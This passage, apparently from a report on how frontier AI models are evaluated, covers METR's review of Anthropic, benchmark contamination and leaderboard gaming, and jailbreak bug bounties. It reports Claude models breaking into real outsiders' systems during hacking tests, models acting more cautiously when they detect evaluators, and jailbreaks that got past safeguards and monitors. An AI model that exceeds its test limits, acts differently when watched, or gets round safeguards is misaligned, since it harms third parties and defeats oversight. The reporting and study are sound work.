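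The findings about scale are probably the most reliable, since they depend mainly on counting agents and messages. The account of motives depends more on interpreting the agents' reasoning correctly. The outside team gave the public a much fuller picture of that week than it had before, but someone else would have to investigate the rest of the summer.

### Anthropic's claims about its own risks

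The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, in which AI models have aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe this way was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although their review was fairly light and relied solely on the internal version of that report.

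METR did far more work for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Such a speedup matters because a company whose models help improve its next models could advance too fast for outsiders, or its own safety staff, to keep up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work between 12 August and 29 October, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also let METR see data on training, computing power and staff numbers, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models.

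METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, was due to AI, but was very unsure about that too.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that progress on this index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but different choices in the analysis could give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

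METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Its confidence came largely from material it could not print, and a cautious reader who saw only the published numbers could believe that progress had sped up only a little.

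The company's reason is plausible, because rivals would value details of how a leading laboratory speeds up its research. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, and METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have interpreted it differently. For now, the public has to trust METR's judgement, much as it must trust a government tester with classified results.

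Access to unreleased models clearly changed what METR could find. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there had been a single jump, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the scores of unreleased models makes this much harder to argue. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speed-up, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result.

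METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met that threshold, citing its expectations of future models rather than its observations of current ones. The timing does not prove that METR's review caused the announcement.

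### The same model in government and private tests

Few public cases exist in which government and private testers evaluated the same model, which would allow a direct comparison of their findings. The US centre has published little about unreleased American models, and private evaluators seldom choose the same questions as a government.

DeepSeek's R1-0528 is one of the better cases for comparing private and government tests. DeepSeek released the model's weights in May 2025, so METR and NIST's centre could both test it without the company's permission. METR published a report on DeepSeek and Qwen models on 27 June, which found that DeepSeek's newest models could do about as much on their own as the leading models of late 2024. NIST's centre published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models on 30 September, which found that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering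 and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best.

The two testers agreed that DeepSeek was behind, although METR measured the gap in time and NIST in tasks solved. NIST also tested security and found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average twelve times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that someone had slipped into their work. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. METR's report covered what the models could do on their own, so it can't be used to check these figures.

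GPT-5 provides a second case, because NIST used it as one of its American comparison models. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* summarises the private test. METR considered whether GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and escaping human control, or by sabotaging its developers' work. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. NIST ran GPT-5 through benchmarks to measure how far DeepSeek was behind the American models. The two sets of results don't conflict, but the tests had different purposes.

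The third case shows how testing itself can go wrong. UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a capture-the-flag challenge on a simulated network. UK AISI deliberately left the model connected to the internet, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August and has since stopped allowing internet access by default.

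Something similar had happened in private tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into other people's systems during tests that one private evaluation partner had built. The partner told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, then discovered that the search had missed some. Its later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

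The staff time spent on a test is rarely public, so this table shows how long after a model's release each tester published its results.

| Model | Government test | Private test | How the findings compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | NIST's centre, after about four months: behind American models, and much easier to hijack or jailbreak | METR, after about one month: similar in ability to leading models of late 2024 | Both found that DeepSeek was behind. Only NIST's centre tested security |
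| GPT-5 | NIST's centre, after about eight weeks: used as a comparison model for DeepSeek | METR, on the day of release: a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes | No conflict, but no common scale |
| Claude models in hacking tests | UK AISI, 43 runs with Mythos 5: unsanctioned actions in nine | One evaluation partner, tests with several versions: four known break-ins | Both saw models harm outsiders. The models and instructions differed |

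The last row does not show that Mythos 5 was much more dangerous than the models in the private tests, because the tests measured different things. UK AISI counted unsanctioned actions in a small number of runs with internet access. Anthropic searched for break-ins across a very large number of transcripts, and in most of them the model may have had no way to reach the internet. An attack is also more excusable if the instructions led the model to treat the system as simulated than if they made clear that it was real.

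These comparisons also cannot show which kind of tester is more accurate, because the tests themselves are the main way to learn a model's true abilities. Two testers may agree because both are right, or because both missed the same thing after using similar tasks or failing to get past the same safeguard. Their findings may differ because one used a different scaffold, tested a newer version of the model, or had a few more days to improve its prompts.

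The published cases are also unrepresentative. Private evaluators may have unpublished results, as the US centre does. No government has published anything comparable to METR's November assessment of Anthropic, so nobody can say whether officials with the same access would have reached the same conclusion.

A better experiment would give a government tester and a private one the same version of a model for the same two weeks, with the same questions to answer, and publish both reports. A developer could easily arrange this. Comparing the reports would show how much the results depend on who does the testing.

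### Staff, cost and the shortage of hard tests

Private evaluators do a lot with very few people. One METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In the autumn, one person from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. These findings suggest that nobody had looked very hard before. A team this small cannot repeat the exercise at every company whenever the systems change.

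METR published only two evaluation reports on new models between January and September 2026, on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, partly because it chose to put more effort into investigating companies. Most new models reached the public without a METR report.

METR, the best-known private evaluator, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Even if the commitments cover several years, METR may now have more to spend than the US centre, though still less than UK AISI.

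Even with money, finding qualified staff takes time. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, or some of the developers' work goes unchecked. He also said that auditors need to talk to employees, because even a million documents can be useless to them. By his standard, the three-person team that spent six days at OpenAI was very small.

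Computing is expensive too, especially when evaluators use AI to study AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 worth of computing at OpenAI's public prices, and OpenAI paid for it. A small academic group could not have paid for the same analysis itself.

Evaluators are also short of time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they now get days with a model before release, instead of the weeks they once had (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Several testers often share one connection with capped usage, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a large test. Even an unlimited budget wouldn't help much if the developer has already set a release date.

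The shortage of hard tests may be the most difficult problem. When every leading model scores about 95% on a benchmark, the scores no longer show which is most capable. Cisco, a networking company, could not find a suitable benchmark for its new security models, so it had to write its own. METR also lacked hard enough tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its highest estimate for the model was far beyond what those tasks could reliably measure.

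Longer tasks would help, but they cost more to prepare because someone has to pay skilled people to do each task to find out how long it takes them. If three experts each spend 40 hours on one task, a single data point requires 120 hours of specialist work. The task may also contain a bug that only a very capable model will find and exploit, and the evaluator then has to decide again what counts as cheating.

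Test results are harder to interpret when models recognise that they are being tested. Researchers at Transluce, another non-profit, gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. An evaluator who finds careful behaviour may therefore be measuring only how the model behaves with evaluators.

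Hacking tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Models could not have learned the answers to such a test from the internet. But Canal said that to build it responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments.

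At those prices, a benchmark with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model on it. It would also lose value quickly, because a responsible evaluator would want to report the flaws to the software's makers, and their fixes would reveal the answers to future models. One leading AI company suggested to Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws, which is an alarming idea after the incidents of that summer.

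A government tester could have an advantage in tests that use unpublished software flaws. The National Security Agency may already hold such flaws for its intelligence work, so it would not have to buy them, although it might be reluctant to expose them to an AI company's model.

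## Open benchmarks and public leaderboards

A benchmark with published questions is much easier to use than one built on secret software flaws. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can run it, without a contract or the developer's permission. Developers also run these benchmarks and quote the scores when they release a model.

### Building and scoring a benchmark

SWE-bench, a widely used programming test released in 2023, is built from real bug reports in 12 open-source projects and the code changes programmers made to fix them. A model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A computer then runs two sets of tests the model can't see, one that fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and another that checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model solves the task only if every test passes, and its score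 is the share of tasks it solves.

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair or impossible. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 in a version called SWE-bench Verified, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

The number of tasks limits how precise a score can be. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, this is 1.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. If a company advertises a one-point lead on such a test, the difference may be due to chance.

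Computers can mark code by running it, but written answers are harder to mark because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways. Testers often give another language model a detailed marking guide and have it mark the answers. Nine countries and the EU compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises checking such a grader against human judgements on a sample of answers. The network also warns that evaluators may gradually come to measure what a machine can easily mark instead of what they wanted to measure.

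### What "open" can mean

People call a benchmark open for several reasons, and each kind of openness lets outsiders check something different.

| What is public | What outsiders can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks and answers | Rerun the test and look for bad questions | Models may have learned the answers |
| The code | Check how the test prompts models and marks answers | The questions may be bad |
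| The results | Compare models, and recalculate rankings if the raw data is included | Developers may have kept their worse scores private |
| The method, with hidden tasks | Judge whether the design makes sense | Nobody outside can find a wrong answer in the key |

SWE-bench Verified has public tasks and code. A new US government programme, which NIST (2026) described in July, keeps its tasks hidden. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them and scores them all the same way.

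### Software that private and government testers share

Running a benchmark requires code that sends each question to the model, collects the answer and marks it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, publishes a free library for this called the Language Model Evaluation Harness. UK AISI's Inspect does a similar job and can also test agents, which use tools over many steps. In June 2026, UK AISI counted more than 200 ready-made evaluations in a companion collection and over 240 contributors to Inspect.

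Both private and government testers use Inspect. Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly to avoid duplicating work (*Apollo is adopting Inspect*). METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect, and Epoch AI uses it for the benchmarks it runs itself. The US centre used Inspect's standard agent in April 2026 to test the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI).

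Shared software makes it easier for one group to repeat another's test. But testers who use the same software may share its bugs, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Inspect's code is public, so outsiders have a chance to find such bugs.

### Questions that leak into training data

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. To check whether this had happened with SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the correct fix and 15 turns to get details from the other model.

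All three models had memorized some of the tasks. Gemini received only one task's ID and reproduced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. Claude quoted a comment from the original code verbatim.

This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. OpenAI did find signs that seeing the answers helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the bug report did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate software version that introduced it.

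Comparing public tests with hidden ones can also reveal leaks, but the results are easy to misread. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro seemed about as capable as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on the benchmarks CAISI selected. V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-bench Verified, against 79% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap was much wider on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI built, where V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

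GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model, followed almost the same pattern as DeepSeek's model, with 73% on the public test and 41% on the hidden one. DeepSeek's scores therefore don't necessarily mean that it trained its model on the public test. PortBench may instead be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

### Graders that reject correct answers

OpenAI also examined 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a detail the bug report never mentioned. One test required a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for fixes to different bugs.

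That makes about 82 faulty tasks out of 500. If no one could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. In February 2026, OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring leading models and stopped reporting scores on it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but soon withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, where it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If all the broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored much above 70%, so models were evidently passing some of them. OpenAI found that some tests were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The faults therefore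 distort scores in both directions, so lowering the maximum score is not enough to correct for them.

OpenAI has a stake in these judgments because its models compete on both benchmarks. But the tasks it criticised are public, so a rival can read the same bug reports and decide whether OpenAI is right.

### Different settings, different scores

Two companies can use the same questions and still produce scores that are hard to compare, because one may let its model reason for longer or give it several attempts at each task. A model with a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five independent attempts.

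Four popular evaluation libraries run the same science benchmark with different prompts and temperatures (a setting for how random a model's answers are), according to a comparison reported by The Decoder. EleutherAI's library sets the temperature to zero. Differences in setup matter most for agents, because the choice of scaffolding has a huge effect on their scores, according to Epoch AI.

Government testers have the same problem. CAISI warned that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffolding and limits on how much text a model may process. UK AISI found that raising the limit on computing power changed how capable agents seemed and how fast the best models seemed to be improving.

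Developers don't appear to exploit this freedom much, at least on simple tests. When Epoch AI reran GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, on leading models from 2023 to 2025, its results were close to most developers' own scores. But clever scaffolding can do little to raise scores on multiple-choice questions, so this is only weak evidence about how companies report their scores on agent tests.

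### FrontierMath and OpenAI's money

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and kept mostly private to stop them leaking into training data. When OpenAI introduced its o3 model in December 2024, it announced a score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had managed less than 2%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch's contract with OpenAI had prevented it from revealing this sooner, even to mathematicians who were writing the problems, and Epoch's associate director apologised.

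Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set, which Epoch keeps for its own checks. Epoch is free to test any model and publish the results. However, the holdout set was unfinished when OpenAI announced its score. Epoch's lead mathematician said he believed the score, but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself (The Decoder).

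OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems, and there is no public evidence that it broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from having a test without training on it. It can test ten versions of a model on the problems and release the one that scores highest, which rivals without access to the problems cannot do.

A government tester can also rely on a developer's test. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro included FrontierScience, a benchmark that OpenAI developed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first on it, and the small GPT-5.4 mini beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was ahead on every other benchmark for which CAISI reported both scores. The two-point gap between them could be chance, but a benchmark from a neutral source would have avoided the question of whether the test favored OpenAI's models.

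### Chatbot Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Chatbot Arena, now known as Arena, has no fixed questions to leak. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena calculates each model's score from the votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that people also use to rank sports teams. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

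P = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 15-point lead about 52%. Small differences can still change a model's rank, because many leading models have similar scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that some developers tested many unannounced variants of a model and published only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

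The team also found that models from large companies appeared in more contests. Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the data, while 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. Companies can train their models on the data they receive. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

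Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study because they thought Arena was showing one of those models too rarely. Their stake in the results is a reason to check the figures, and Arena did check them.

Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena was a version customised to please human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. People who saw the ranking and downloaded Llama 4 got a different model.

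### The gain from publishing only the best score

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 1,200. Each variant receives a limited number of votes, so its measured score will be a little too high or too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured score will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations, or 15 points, above the true score. A developer that publishes only that score gains those points without improving the model.

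| Equally good variants tested | Average gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had an interval of roughly 20 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 10 if these are the usual 95% intervals.

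Arena replied that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but a developer that picks its best score takes advantage of this noise.

Arena had a stronger objection to the researchers' simulation, in which private testing could add 100 points. That gain depends on how widely scores vary, and Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the amount of variation themselves. Their paper also gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. If the variants were equally good, a gain of 100 points from ten would require a standard deviation of about 65, far more than in the researchers' own experiment. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

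Arena also argued that new votes soon remove the bias. If half of a model's votes are cast after its release, a 15-point boost from luck shrinks to about 7.5 points, and it keeps shrinking with more votes. This helps people who check the leaderboard months later, but many people will only see the score on launch day.

If the variants really differ, fresh votes do not remove all the benefit of testing several. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a bigger gap than chance would usually produce. Arena approves of developers using its site to find their best model. But the winner is only the one Arena's visitors like most, and a developer that can try 27 variants has a real advantage over one that can afford to build only one model.

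The two sides agreed more than their tone suggested about how much data open models receive. Arena put open models' share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. Singh and colleagues published figures of 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%.

### What Arena changed

Arena, then called LMArena, revised its rules within weeks. Its new policy, published in May 2025, let any developer test several variants. If a developer tested more than ten at once, the released model's score would be "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena also promised to publish a list of retired models and all the vote data behind the leaderboard.

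The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter in some respects and vaguer in others. Any score that includes votes from before a model's release now counts as preliminary, however few variants the developer tested. Developers that want a public score shortly before release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release, which should prevent another case like Llama 4. But Arena now requires "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000, and promises to share only "a fraction" of its data.

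Arena did not accept the researchers' main recommendation, that every private score be made permanently public. Developers can still test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw the weak ones. Some of these developers are also Arena's customers. Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that use Arena to evaluate models.

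Arena publishes changes to its methods in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In May 2026, it reported that voters in one type of contest favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company. It adjusted the scores for both. In October, it replaced a measure of how quickly agents recover from mistakes, because agents that made no mistakes had received no credit, and reported that many models' scores shifted. Any tester might make errors like these, and users can take them into account because Arena disclosed them.

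### Tests too dangerous to publish

Hiding a test, such as one in mathematics, protects the validity of its scores. If the test covers dangerous biology, hiding it also protects the public, because the answers could serve as a partial manual. Publishing detailed results can be risky too, since a list of the steps each model got right would help an attacker choose a model.

Some hacking tests are safe to publish. CAISI built one from 285 difficult challenges on a training platform developed by Arizona State University, where the targets are exercises rather than real systems. A test that uses an unfixed flaw in real software has to stay secret at least until the maker releases a fix and users install it. Biological weapons have no equivalent fix, so the most dangerous biology tests may have to stay secret indefinitely.

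NIST tested the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on both public and private benchmarks, and switched off the safeguards of the closed American models it used for comparison. An outsider could rerun the public benchmarks, but the American models might score lower because their normal safeguards would make them refuse some tasks.

When a benchmark's problems are secret, fewer people can find mistakes in them. Epoch AI reports errors in 43% of the problems in the three easier tiers of FrontierMath's first version and 40% of those in the hardest tier. If a model can't get credit for 43% of the problems, its highest possible score is 57%. Epoch corrects for this in its combined index by rescaling the scores, so that a raw 40% becomes about 70%. People who read the early scores could not make this correction. Mathematicians would probably have found the errors sooner if the problems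 had been public, but models could then have learned the answers.

CAISI's PortBench could have similar faults, and outsiders can't check whether its tests reject good programs. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, but the public has to take CAISI's word for this.

Hidden questions also become less secret with use. To test a closed model, an evaluator usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could in principle record them. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included reasoning puzzles that their makers call "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. An evaluator can more easily keep a test secret from the developer of an open-weight model. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud computers it controlled, so it did not have to send PortBench to DeepSeek.

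A tester can let a second group inspect its questions in confidence, and it can also publish old questions when it replaces them. Outsiders would find the mistakes in published questions late, but they would know how far to trust the tester's next set.

### What open benchmarks and government testers each do better

Sceptics can examine an open benchmark for flaws. OpenAI could point to the exact line in a SWE-bench test that rejected good work, and Cohere's researchers could challenge Arena using largely Arena's own data. Outsiders cannot check a classified benchmark this way. Open benchmarks also cover far more models than government testing does. Arena added models to its leaderboards on 17 days between 1 and 26 October 2026, a pace that a government office writing a full report on each model could not match.

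A government tester can use secret tasks on unreleased models with their safeguards switched off. It can also draw on other agencies' knowledge. In 2025, NIST tested DeepSeek's models on 19 benchmarks, some of which it had built with other federal agencies. A government can also assign its testers work that volunteers might neglect. The US centre's assigned tasks include building and updating evaluations related to national security (NIST (2026)).

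Government testers still depend heavily on open benchmarks. CAISI used nine benchmarks to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro and described only two of them as held-out. One of the other seven was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned two months earlier. If academics and private groups stopped building and repairing public tests, the government would have to replace many of the tests it uses.

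## Bug bounties and public red-teaming contests

Bug bounties and red-teaming contests pay people to look for flaws that a benchmark's makers didn't think to test for. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for flaw reports that meet stated rules. A contest is shorter, with prizes and usually a leaderboard. Software companies ran bounties long before AI companies did, and the Pentagon announced one in 2016.

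### From application to disclosure

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is a typical example. The company sets the scope and pays for universal jailbreaks that extract detailed information about biological threats. A universal jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions instead of just one. Anyone who finds an ordinary security hole in Anthropic's computers has to report it elsewhere.

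Researchers apply to join Anthropic's bounty programme through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic gives those it accepts a set of harmful questions and free access to its most advanced model with the current safeguards. They may use it only for authorised testing. People who attack a model without permission may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit.

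Staff triage each report by checking that the flaw is real, new and within scope, and deciding how urgent it is. To judge a jailbreak, they can compare the answers with those of a model without safeguards. In the tests that *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. Anthropic's bounty pays up to $35,000, on a sliding scale, for a new universal jailbreak, and the company alone decides what qualifies.

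The company then tries to fix the flaw. With ordinary software, researchers usually give the maker time to do so before publishing their findings. Participants in Anthropic's programme can disclose that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to describe a jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Another developer with the same weakness may therefore not learn of it unless Anthropic shares the information.

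Triage has become harder because AI can write a convincing report of a flaw that doesn't exist. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) described complaints from large technology companies that so many poorly researched reports were arriving that they hid the real ones. GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a similar influx, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A private programme is easier to manage, but it gives up some of the openness that made crowdsourcing attractive.

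### Why AI flaws are harder to define, reproduce and fix

The same input often triggers an ordinary software bug every time, but a language model's answers vary at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. OpenAI (2026) requires an attack that hijacks one of its AI agents to work at least 50% of the time to qualify for its safety bounty. If an attack works exactly half the time and a staff member tries it ten times, there is a 38% chance that it will succeed fewer than five times and appear not to qualify.

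It is also hard to say what counts as a flaw, because a request to find software vulnerabilities or write a persuasive email may have an honest or a criminal purpose. This ambiguity had serious consequences in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released it, and on Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

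Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor because several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the government did lift the controls on 30 June. Anthropic blamed part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

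Anthropic has since drafted a jailbreak severity scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero regardless of the other factors.

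That makes severity depend on the rest of the world as well as the model. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal it just before then could have been severe. The same answer today would score zero, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell. For the same reason, a jailbreak could lose most of its value a week after a bounty hunter finds it, if another company releases a more capable model.

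Repairs to AI systems are also less certain than repairs to ordinary software. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, then run a test to confirm the fix. In response to the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests from people writing and debugging code. More training does not always help either. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which agents became easier to hijack after training on more examples of these attacks.

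Researchers and companies can disagree about whether a flaw exists. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, covered one such dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic said that some of a researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company may have been right, but a bounty has no independent party to decide.

### Anthropic's search for universal jailbreaks

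Anthropic has published more about its results than most companies. Its first bounty for classifiers tested a prototype system guarding an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people attacked the system over two months. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, but nobody found one. The result is less impressive because the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

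The amount of effort behind such a result is uncertain. Anthropic's web page gives more than 3,000 hours, while the research paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a mean estimate of 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The team checked its estimates against participants' self-reported hours. Some people may also join for the free access. Anthropic's researchers excluded users whose requests rarely triggered the filters when they counted attack attempts for *Constitutional Classifiers++*.

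Anthropic then invited the public to attack an improved version that refused far fewer harmless questions. Between 3 and 10 February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. The challenge was to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody managed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

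If Anthropic had closed the challenge after five days, it would have reported another clean result. The late successes may have come from persistence, or from the cash prizes that Anthropic announced only on the third day. Participants had one advantage over real attackers, who would have to follow an answer's instructions to find out whether it was detailed enough, because an automatic grader told them immediately. The payout came to about $15 per hour of work, though nearly all participants earned nothing.

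Anthropic ran another bounty before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model* reported that participants found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made early progress towards one.

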